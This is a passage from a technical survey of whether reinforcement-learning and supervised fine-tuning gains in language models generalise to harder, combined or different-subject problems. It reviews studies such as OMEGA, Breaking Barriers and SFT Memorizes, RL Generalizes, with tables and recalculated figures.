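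Extra computation at the time of answering raised success at every route length, but success still fell steeply as routes grew longer. The models wrote ten routes for each question, and a program kept either the most common or the shortest. Even when the program kept the shortest, the models trained by reinforcement learning only matched supervised models that wrote a single route.

The range of training problems matters more than the number of solutions to each. With a tenth of the possible training records, models trained on one solution to each of many questions scored about 94% on new maps, while those trained on 32 solutions to each of fewer questions scored 82%. Tong and colleagues checked this on real word problems by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on roughly 1,000 solutions from one category of MathQA, a set of problems labelled with the operations they require. Choosing problems that covered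 as many different sets of operations as possible raised accuracy from 70% to 82%. Choosing many problems for each of fewer sets gave 74%, and using ten solutions per problem gave 72%.

### Harder, combined and disguised problems

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test of these shifts for pretrained models. It uses 40 programs to generate mathematics problems at chosen levels of difficulty, and pairs training problems with three kinds of shifted test.

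An *exploratory* test makes a familiar kind of problem harder. For example, a model might learn to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, then have to count those in a regular dodecagon.

A *compositional* test combines two skills that the model practised separately. For example, a model that has practised finding the roots of polynomials and the greatest common divisor (GCD) of whole numbers might have to find the GCD of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. The first factors into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and the second into (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1.

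A *transformative* test looks like a familiar problem but needs a different approach. In training, the model might count the five-letter words it can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts by working through the possible numbers of Cs. The test asks for the number of *n*-letter words when there are *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Working through cases is impractical when *n* is unspecified. The model can instead start with the 3ⁿ words that unlimited letters would allow and subtract the three that repeat one letter throughout, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

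Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each test. In the exploratory tests, they trained the model on the two easiest levels and tested it on the third. Dziri (2025), a co-author, gives the average gains in a summary also titled *OMEGA*.

| Test | Matched gain (points) | Shifted gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, average | 38 | 19 |
| Exploratory, logic puzzles | 61 | 53 |
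| Exploratory, geometry | 31 | 8 |
| Transformative, rank of a matrix | 56 | −30 |

On average, half of the gain reached problems one level harder, but the share varied from about a quarter in geometry to almost nine tenths in logic puzzles. It could also run out quickly. For GCDs of whole numbers, training on the first two levels raised accuracy on the third from 6% to 10%, and even training on the first four levels left accuracy on the fifth at 3%. (These tests all go from easy to hard; the evidence on the opposite direction came up with matched tests.)

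Gains on problems that combined skills were much smaller. Training raised accuracy on one separate skill, solving problems about rotating polygons, from 13% by almost 70 points. Most gains on combined problems were 6 points or less, and there was no gain on problems that combined GCDs with polynomial roots. The two best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains mostly disappeared when Sun and colleagues replaced the skills in training with related ones.

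Sun and colleagues use a demanding definition of composition. They exclude problems that a model could solve by using one skill and then the other, so the combined problem may need an idea that neither skill supplies. For example, someone who can find common divisors of numbers and roots of polynomials must still realise that polynomials have common divisors too. A model that fails such a problem may still be able to carry a result from one step to the next.

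Scores on transformative problems mostly stayed near 0% after training. Matrix rank was an exception. The model solved 70% of the shifted problems before training and about 40% after, even though its score on the matched test rose by 56 points. Choosing between the two models by the matched test would therefore have favored the worse model for the shifted problems. Each model here trained on a single narrow family of problems, so the source of the change is clear, but the damage is probably larger than in ordinary training on a broad mixture.

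The paper also tested four leading models of early 2025, whose accuracy fell from near 100% on easy levels to around zero on the hardest. Those models are several generations old, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but one detail of how they failed is still useful. On problems about the rank of a matrix, calculation made up about 65% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at the easiest level and under 40% at the seventh, where the model guessed instead. The calculations it did make were, if anything, more reliable at the harder levels. A guarantee based on adding up the errors of individual steps doesn't apply when a model stops carrying out those steps.

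### Can reinforcement learning teach a model to combine skills?

OMEGA's compositional training includes no combined problems. Several later experiments included some in training and got better results. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used functions that transform strings, and defined a skill as the ability to predict a function's output. Once a model knew the functions *f* and *g* individually, reinforcement learning taught it to work out *g*(*f*(*x*)) for combinations it hadn't seen. It could also handle combinations of more functions than it had seen in training. The ability carried over to a different task without training on combined problems from that task, as long as the model already had the new task's basic skills.

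*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less optimistic result on chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. Without those, it brought none, even though the model could solve the parts. The paper notes the tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

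The difference may come from how often the model succeeds by chance at the start of training. In GRPO, a group of rollouts that are all wrong has no effect on the model. If a model solves a combined problem 10% of the time, 81% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one success. At 0.5%, only 8% do, leaving few groups that can improve the model. Chains of three to five parts offer more chances to fail than pairs of functions, so the model may need to practice on short chains first. Neither paper's results prove this explanation, but a researcher could test it by measuring the success rate before training.

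*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) tests whether reinforcement learning does more than make existing solutions more frequent, using a model whose pretraining data are fully known. The model first learns simple rules for rewriting symbols, then trains with a reward for the correct final result. Afterwards, it solves new problems that the pretrained model rarely solves even with far more attempts. If reinforcement learning had only made existing solutions more frequent, the pretrained model should have matched it with that many attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions helps at first and then levels off. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new combinations, at least when the model has learned the basic rules well. By contrast, reinforcement learning took the shortest-path models no further than supervised training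 had.

Larger pretrained models also benefit from training on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trains models on linked pairs of problems, where solving the second requires the answer to the first, and tests them on three linked problems. It compares them with models trained by reinforcement learning on the original, separate problems.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Trained on separate problems (%) | Trained on linked pairs (%) | Difference (points) |
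|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 69.4 | 29.1 |
| 8 | 46.4 | 73.7 | 27.3 |
| 14 | 70.1 | 80.4 | 10.3 |
| 30 | 58.5 | 78.4 | 19.9 |

These differences are large, but they don't show whether the model got better at combining parts or only at solving each one. If errors are independent, a model that solves each part with probability *a* solves all three with probability *a*³. An improvement from about 74% to 89% on individual parts would then be enough to explain the 4-billion-parameter model's rise from 40.3% to 69.4%. Separating the two explanations requires measuring how often a model solves the whole problem when it can solve every part, as Tong and colleagues did.

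Training on combined tasks seems to improve the individual skills too, but training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks, according to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026). The paper recommends favouring multi-step problems with checkable answers over exercises on single skills.

Length and structure can also affect a combined problem separately. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers. With 2, 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 18, all of these work:

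- (2 + 4) × (6 − 3)
- ((3 + 6) × 4) / 2
- 6 × (4 − (3 − 2))

The three expressions each use three operations but nest them differently. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and with arrangements of brackets they had never seen. They learned balanced expressions, like the first, before deeply nested ones. They remained weak on expressions that nest to the right, like the third, even compared with others of equal depth. This may be because a model writing the third expression from left to right has to write the 6 before it has worked out the bracket. A test that sorted these problems only by the number of operations would group all three solutions together and hide the weakness.

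## Do gains in one subject carry over to others?

Gains sometimes carry over from one subject to another, depending on which is used for training and which for testing. Mathematics scores often rise after reinforcement learning on other subjects, while training on mathematics does little to raise scores in medicine, finance or logic puzzles. One explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. Transfer would then depend on the model's pretraining as well as on how similar the two subjects are.

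### Eighteen trained models

In the broadest comparison, *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 publicly available models trained with reinforcement learning against the models they started from. It used 16 benchmarks in three subjects: mathematics, code, and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points on benchmarks in subjects that a model's reinforcement learning had included and fell by 3.19 points on benchmarks in other subjects.

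These figures are weighted averages. If benchmark *t* has *N*ₜ problems that each model attempted *R*ₜ times, and accuracy went from *B*ₜ to *A*ₜ, the average gain is

Δ = Σ *N*ₜ*R*ₜ(*A*ₜ − *B*ₜ) / Σ *N*ₜ*R*ₜ

so a benchmark with many problems counts for more. The paper also gives a pooled odds ratio:

*θ* = Σ *N*ₜ*R*ₜ*A*ₜ(1 − *B*ₜ) / Σ *N*ₜ*R*ₜ*B*ₜ(1 − *A*ₜ)

For a single benchmark, the odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer after training divided by the odds before. A value above 1 means improvement. A rise from 60% to 70% gives (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.3), or about 1.6, and a rise from 85% to 95% gives about 3.4, because the second removes a larger share of the errors.

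The averages conceal an enormous spread.

| Model | Trained on | Change inside (points) | Change outside (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | mathematics | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| OREAL-7B | mathematics | −0.4 | +8.4 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B | code | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-14B | code | +25.0 | +24.3 |
| Thespis-Llama-3.1-8B | chat | −26.0 | −4.7 |

(The paper's text gives DeepScaleR's gain inside the training subjects as 5.1 points.) Without the two Absolute Zero models, the table's average change is −0.2 points inside the training subjects and −3.7 outside them, so the average gain inside comes from two of the 18 models.

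Those two gains are doubtful. Before training, the 7B model scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, while the 3B model from the same family scored 67.3%. The 7B model probably could write such programs but didn't present them in a format the scoring program accepted, a problem discussed in a later section.

The model's average loss of 23.3 points outside code depends heavily on how the benchmarks are weighted. The model improved on six of the nine outside benchmarks, including a rise from 11.4% to 80.1% on GSM8K. But on LegalBench, a collection of legal questions, it fell from 61.7% to 17.5%. No other outside benchmark fell by more than 7.6 points, so LegalBench must carry at least 43% of the weight. With equal weights, the average would be a gain of 14 points. Both averages are valid, but the weighted one mostly reflects the drop on LegalBench.

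### One model trained three ways

Comparing each model with its starting model shows what one developer's recipe did to one model. It can't show that the subject of the training data caused the differences between models, because the 18 models also differ in starting model, algorithm and amount of training. For example, the five models trained only on code gained an average of 15.4 points in mathematics, more than the 9.5 they gained in code. The larger gain in mathematics may not be due to training on code, because three of the five are Absolute Zero models, including the one with the suspicious jump on GSM8K.

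Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled study. They used GRPO to train three copies of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with the same settings and 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge questions. Since only the data differed, any differences between the copies must come from the data or from chance variation between training runs. The significance tests account for chance in the answers but not in the training, so the study supports a causal claim, but a weaker one than several runs per subject would.

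The table shows the average change in each subject, calculated from the paper's scores with every benchmark counted equally.

| Trained on | Mathematics (4 tests) | Code (7 tests) | Knowledge (5 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over from mathematics to code and from knowledge questions to mathematics, but not from mathematics or code to knowledge questions. The equal-weight averages are consistent with these conclusions. The averages also show that training on code didn't help mathematics in this model, although it seemed to help in the 18 models.

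The size of the outside loss is much less certain, because it depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. With the paper's weights, the copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 outside it. With equal weights, the twelve outside benchmarks show an average gain of 0.5 points. Scores rose on eight of them, and only MedQA (2.8 points) and the financial test FinBench (7.3 points) fell by more than half a point. The safer conclusion is that this training damaged performance on financial questions and had little effect on most other outside subjects.

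The copy trained on knowledge questions got worse on the knowledge tests, even though its average reward rose by 71% during training. It learned something about its training questions, but those came from a general collection, while the tests cover medicine, law, finance and facts in tables. The tests are therefore not matched to the training data, although both are labelled as knowledge.

To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues had a language model sort the steps in sample solutions into types such as planning, calculating and checking. Mathematics and code had the most similar mixtures of steps, with a divergence of 0.18. The divergence was 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions and 0.69 between code and knowledge questions. The similarity between mathematics and code may help explain why mathematics helps code. But the measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain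 why knowledge questions helped mathematics but not the reverse.

The result also varies with the starting model. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in that subject and 1.4 outside it, and both gains were statistically significant. This is better described as a large gain of which about a fifth carried over, though Hu and colleagues count it as further evidence of poor generalisation because the gap between the two gains is again about 5 points.

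They also trained the mathematics version for longer. Between 100 and 1,200 training steps, the inside gain grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points and the outside loss grew from 0.3 to 1.5. After one epoch, this longer run scored 72.6% on MATH-500, while the main run scored 87.1% with apparently the same settings. This 14.5-point difference is several times larger than the effects under study, which casts some doubt on comparisons between the runs. It may come from a change in scoring.

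Other experiments disagree about whether training on mathematics improves coding. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves puzzle solving but often makes models worse at coding. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), which trains models to pick the best of several candidate solutions, agrees with Hu and colleagues that training on mathematics helps coding more than training on code helps mathematics. Training on mathematics can therefore improve coding, but not reliably.

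### From symbols to detective stories

Another approach is to train a model on reasoning with no subject matter at all. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, did this with three kinds of symbolic problem:

- In *deduction*, the model must find which variables are true and which are false so that a set of logical formulas holds.
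- In *induction*, it must continue a sequence of numbers such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. (The pattern is to double, subtract 4, double, add 3 and repeat, so the next number is 106.)
- In *abduction*, it must work backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on solutions from two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B. Huan and colleagues found that gains in mathematics from this method, supervised fine-tuning, carry over less well than gains from reinforcement learning (the next section covers that comparison). They then tested the fine-tuned models on five sets of problems in ordinary language, including detective puzzles, logical arguments and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia.

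The largest gain, highlighted in the abstract, is 14.6 points on one test, WinoWhy, where a version of Llama-3.1-8B went from 48.6% to 63.2%. In WinoWhy, the model judges whether an explanation is plausible, so the starting score is close to what guessing would give. Averaged over all five tests, the best Llama version rose from 55.4% to 59.2% and the best Qwen version from 68.4% to 71.0%. Each is the best of 32 versions, trained with different combinations of problems, teachers and fine-tuning methods. Of the 64 versions, 34 scored below their starting model's average.

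Success on the symbolic problems did not reliably predict success on the realistic ones. All four versions below trained on deduction. "Up-scaling" inserts new layers into the model and trains only those, and "upcycling" adds trainable copies of parts of existing layers.

| Version | Teacher | Change on symbolic deduction (points) | Average change on realistic tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, up-scaling | Llama | +23.7 | +3.3 |
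| Llama-3.1-8B, up-scaling | Qwen | +56.0 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, upcycling | Llama | −7.7 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, upcycling | Qwen | +12.3 | +2.6 |

The version that gained the most on the matched test got worse on realistic problems, and another version improved on realistic problems despite getting worse on the matched test. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model learns better from a teacher in its own family because the two have similar styles. Both models here fit that explanation, but after training on abduction, the best version of each had learned from the other family's teacher.

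The paper attributes the gains on realistic tasks to reasoning skills that the models learned independently of world knowledge. This is hard to accept in full, because the training data included solutions with wrong answers. The Llama teacher solved only 33% of the deduction test. If the training questions were about as hard, roughly two thirds of its deduction solutions were wrong, yet fine-tuning on them helped in two of the rows above. The models may have learned to set out an argument in a more orderly way instead of learning better deduction. Still, seven of the eight upcycled versions of Qwen3-8B improved on average, so training on symbols seems to help that model a little.

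*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* also reports only modest gains when models trained with reinforcement learning on formal data-structure problems are tested on the same problems in realistic language.

### The reweighting account of GRPO

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, offer a general explanation for uneven transfer. They argue that GRPO can make correct solutions more frequent only if the starting model already produces them with some probability.

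Their argument starts from a common form of the training objective, which rewards correct answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. A number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The model that best satisfies this objective gives each solution *y* to a problem the probability

*π*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

where *q*(*y*) is the starting probability and *r*(*y*) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Every correct solution thus has its probability multiplied by the same factor, *a* = exp(1/*β*), and everything is then rescaled to add up to 1. If the starting model succeeds with probability *Q*, the trained model succeeds with probability

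*f*(*Q*) = *aQ* / (1 − *Q* + *aQ*)

In other words, training multiplies the odds of success by *a*. With *a* = 20, as an example:

| Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 69.0 | 59.0 |
| 50 | 95.2 | 45.2 |
| 90 | 99.4 | 9.4 |

The gain is largest when the model sometimes succeeds but often fails. It is small when success is very rare or when there is little left to improve.

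The theorem treats each problem separately and assumes that training has included it, so strictly speaking it does not cover transfer. A real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update for one changes its behaviour on others. The zero in the first row is also an idealisation, since a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability. For any probability above zero, a weak enough penalty allows any improvement, and some training runs have no penalty. In practice, improvement is limited because a model can't be rewarded for a solution it never writes during training.

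Ni and colleagues base their prediction about transfer on experiments with small models, which they trained from scratch on string operations like those in DataAlchemy. They varied how much of each kind of problem appeared in pretraining. When the pretraining data contained no problems that combined two different operations, the models solved none of them, before or after GRPO. When such problems made up 2.5% of the data, the models solved 75% of them before GRPO, which then added up to 10 percentage points.

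One result from Ni and colleagues is an exception to the strict version of the claim. Models that had seen only two-step and three-step problems solved no one-step problems at first, but GRPO on one-step problems raised their accuracy by 6 points. They explain the gain by noting that the longer problems include single steps. A model can therefore have learned the parts of a solution even when its measured success rate is zero.

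### Does transfer follow pretraining?

If the account is right, a model that saw plenty of mathematics in pretraining should get better at mathematics after training on almost any subject. It should get much better at a subject it rarely saw only if it trains on that subject. Yang, Wang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in *When Domains Interact* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. One subject was logic, with problems about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The table gives the gains in points.

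| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved the model's mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. The puzzles are unlikely to have taught the model mathematics, so the training must have brought out something it already had. Part of that may simply be the ability to give an answer in the expected form. On GPQA, where guessing among four options would score 25%, the model started at about 10% and reached only 19.6% after training on mathematics. Since both scores are below chance, the gain of 9 points is hardly evidence of better scientific reasoning.

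*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improves performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics does. A gain in mathematics after training on another subject is therefore poor evidence that the two subjects share a way of reasoning.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar division with six subjects and two larger Qwen2.5 models. Mathematics, code and science improved after training on other subjects, while logic, predicting what programs do, and answering questions about tables each needed their own training. But they interpret the second group differently, concluding that reinforcement learning probably teaches new skills there.

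The need for training in the subject itself doesn't settle this. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model already solved 21% of the logic problems before training on logic, so reweighting could in principle explain its rise to 97.7%. Neither group measured how often each subject appeared in the pretraining data. Both inferred it, partly from the results they wanted to explain.

Stronger evidence comes from giving the starting model many attempts at each problem. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to write programs with only one level of operations solved none of 500 two-level tasks, even with 512 attempts at each. After GRPO, they solved at most 1% of such tasks with 64 attempts at each. When the fine-tuning included two-level tasks, GRPO improved the success rate, but the starting model did as well when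 given 512 attempts.

Other experiments found problems that did become solvable. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a starting model failed some tasks in all 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, 22.6% of those tasks became solvable, with an average success rate of 60%. However, those failures don't prove that the starting model couldn't solve the tasks, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 128 about 28% of the time.

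Both sides could be partly right, because success rates on single steps multiply, as with the linked problems in the previous section. If training raises a model's success rate on each of five steps from 40% to 90%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from about 1% to 59%. The model now regularly solves problems it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step. The results in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* fit this explanation, as does the earlier experiment on rewriting symbols, where the model already knew the basic rules well.

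Training can also leave a model unable to solve problems it could solve before. In their study of overtraining, Chen and colleagues found that some problems unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that trained models still solved about 93% to 99% of what their starting models could solve. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model could not, 39 of them outside mathematics, but overall the models lost more questions than they gained. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training strengthens solutions that are already likely, and that longer training begins to favour rarer ones only once the likely ones are nearly certain.

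The claim that GRPO can't produce new solutions is therefore too strong, unless "new" means made of steps the model could never have taken. It is still a useful guide to transfer. Before expecting a gain in another subject, one can check how often the starting model succeeds there given many attempts.

### Larger models and unclear boundaries

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on a few thousand problems of one kind. Larger models may transfer more. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks. It improved by 4.7 to 20 points on all six coding benchmarks outside its training data. The largest gain was on projects far longer than any in training, where it went from solving one of 20 tasks to solving five. They also compared the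 two models' attempts at tasks that only the trained model solved, and found that it was better at covering every requirement and testing its own work.

These tests cover only coding, but such habits could help in other subjects too. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work from their group in which training a model on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, from 20.5% to 26.3%. They work at Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks and sells such data, so an independent replication would be valuable.

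The boundaries between subjects are also unclear. Hu and colleagues group questions about tables with law and medicine, while Cheng and colleagues treat table questions as a separate subject. Two of Hu and colleagues' 18 models trained on chat and on following instructions, which none of the 16 benchmarks tests directly, yet both have "inside" and "outside" scores. The same results could show more or less transfer if the boundaries were drawn differently.

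The problem is worse for models that have trained on many subjects, because few subjects are then clearly unseen. Even the starting model in the controlled study had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, whose training mixed several subjects, so the study's "outside" subjects were outside only the last round of training. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a large model on a broad mixture, with one subject left out for the second copy, and compare them on that subject. Only a developer with a great deal of computing power could do this, and it would still have to decide which problems belong to the missing subject.

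## Does reinforcement learning generalise where supervised fine-tuning memorises?

Whether a gain carries over may depend on the training method as well as the subject. Many researchers expect gains from reinforcement learning (RL) to carry over better than gains from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The slogan for this view comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). Over the next 22 months, three other groups examined the claim, and their conclusions varied with the conditions they studied.

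### New card values and new words for turning

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In one task, a card game, the model receives four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24, using each card once. In training, J, Q and K all count as 10. In the shifted test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt always states which rule applies. For example, the cards A, 3, 6 and K make 24 as 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 under the training rule, but as (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 under the new one.

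In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city, one action at a time. In training, it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northwest". In the shifted test, it must turn by choosing left, right, slightly left or slightly right. The actions for walking forward and stopping stay the same.

Chu and colleagues first gave the model a short round of SFT, because without it the model couldn't keep to the answer format and every attempt at RL failed. They then trained one copy of this checkpoint with more SFT on expert answers and another with RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives percentage accuracy under the changed rules, measured as the share of hands solved in the card game and the share of individual actions that were correct in navigation.

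| Task | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL raised all four scores, and SFT lowered them. RL's gains in the card game are small, and the RL-trained model still fails on about 85% of the hands, so most of the difference between the two methods comes from the navigation task.

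A separate experiment kept the rules the same and changed only the images. Models trained on New York streets followed routes in nine cities. RL raised the success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, and SFT lowered it to 11.1%. The test has only 18 routes, so the models solved 3 at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT. RL's gain is convincing even on such a small test, but SFT's loss is only one route and could be due to chance.

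### Lost skill or fixed habit?

The paper's example of this kind of failure suggests that the SFT copy fell from 80.8% to 1.3% because it kept using the action words from its training, not because it had lost the ability to navigate. In the example, the directions began with a right turn to face northwest, and the new rule in the prompt allowed only the four relative turns. The model picked out the correct instruction but wrote "northwest" as its action, as it would have done in training.

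The score of 1.3% also suggests a systematic error, since random choice among the six permitted actions would be right about 17% of the time. The scoring magnifies that error because an episode ends after two failed attempts at a step, and every route in the published examples begins with a turn. A model that answers the first turn with a compass direction therefore never reaches the forward steps, which it might well have got right.

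Translating each compass direction into the corresponding turn and scoring the answers again would show whether the failure is just a fixed habit. Chu and colleagues don't report such a score, so the evidence favours that explanation but doesn't prove it. A fixed habit is still a failure to generalise, because the prompt listed the permitted actions, the starting model could use them, and more SFT removed that ability.

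The failure may not be memorisation. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but accuracy under a new rule doesn't measure copying. The tests with changed action words take their routes from the same collection of 1,000 as the training routes, so they can't show whether a model that writes "northwest" has memorised the turn for that route or has learned to follow directions in general and express them in compass terms.

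In the card test, the prompt printed in the paper for the new rule gives the new values, but its description of the answer format still includes the line that J, Q and K count as 10. If the tests used this wording, a model that kept the old values was partly following the prompt. Both copies were given the same wording, though, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

### What equal computation left unequal

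During RL, one copy of the model could attempt each hand several times and received a message after each failure, whereas the SFT copy was trained only on single correct answers. The card test also allowed repeated attempts and counted a hand as solved if any of them succeeded, so it was more like RL training than SFT. RL raised the shifted score by 5.99 points with ten attempts per hand, but by only 0.48 points with one. To test whether the difference in training explained the result, Chu and colleagues fine-tuned on records that included errors and feedback, and the shifted score still fell. They conclude that memorisation comes from SFT itself and not from its data, but one such check cannot establish that.

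Equal computation also meant unequal amounts of training. The paper estimates that training on one token costs 6*N* operations for a model with *N* parameters, and that generating one costs 2*N*. In the card game, RL generated about six tokens for each one it trained on. Training on *D* tokens therefore cost

6*ND* + 2*N* · 6*D* = 18*ND*

which is three times what SFT needs for the same *D*. With the same budget, the SFT copy must have trained on about three times as many tokens as the RL copy (2.7 times in the navigation task), all in one narrow format. That invites overfitting. The shared starting model had also been through SFT, only less of it, and it still scored 80.8% with the new action words. The damage therefore came from the amount of SFT, or from the narrowness of the data, at least as much as from the method. RL couldn't repair it afterwards: when it began from an SFT checkpoint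 that scored below 1% under the new rule, the score didn't recover.

### An audit of published models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked the same question about ordinary mathematics training. They tested more than 20 published reasoning models on twelve benchmarks in three groups: mathematics; "other reasoning", which covered science, coding, planning and medical exam questions; and "non-reasoning", which covered tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

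To measure how far gains in mathematics carried over, they defined a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a benchmark is the change in score divided by the starting model's score, and Δ*R* is the average relative gain over a group. The index for other reasoning is

TI(other) = 100 · Δ*R*(other) / Δ*R*(mathematics)

and the index for non-reasoning tasks has the same form. A positive value means that scores in the group rose along with mathematics.

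The results table lists nine SFT models and six RL models. On non-reasoning tasks, all the SFT models have a negative index and five of the RL models have a positive one. The two groups are much less clearly separated on other reasoning tasks, where eight SFT models have a positive index and two RL models, at 10.0 and 15.8, rank below six of the SFT models.

Even the clean division between RL and SFT models could also be explained by the models they started from. All six RL models started from plain pretrained models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that already had instruction tuning. A model that already follows instructions well has more room to get worse on a test of following instructions.

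### One starting model, two methods

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The RL copy used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The two SFT copies learned from correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, one from solutions with long thinking before the answer and the other from solutions without it. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

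| Test | Starting model | SFT, with thinking | SFT, without thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |

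The SFT copy trained on long thinking nearly matched the RL copy in mathematics and science. But it got worse at coding, where the RL copy improved by 10.9 points, and it lost 26.9 points on instruction following, where the RL copy lost nothing. This is good evidence that the two training recipes had different side effects.

The Transferability Index gives a stranger picture. The next table recalculates it from the scores in the latest version of the paper.

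| | SFT, with thinking | SFT, without thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative gain, mathematics | 1.57 | 0.18 | 1.76 |
| Average relative gain, other reasoning | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.48 |
| Index for other reasoning | 85.7 | 741.5 | 83.9 |
| The same index without ACPBench | −0.5 | −24.9 | 15.0 |

(The paper prints 68.6 for SFT with thinking and 79.6 for RL. The 68.6 is also that SFT copy's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error.)

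By this index both SFT copies transfer better than RL, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Removing ACPBench, one of the four benchmarks, reverses the order. It affects the index this much because the starting model scored only 10.7% on it, so RL's rise to 65.4% is a relative gain of 5.11. RL's next largest relative gain, in coding, is 0.37. The starting score is suspicious because the questions are multiple choice, and guessing would beat 10.7% if they had nine options or fewer. The starting model was probably not giving its answers in the expected form.

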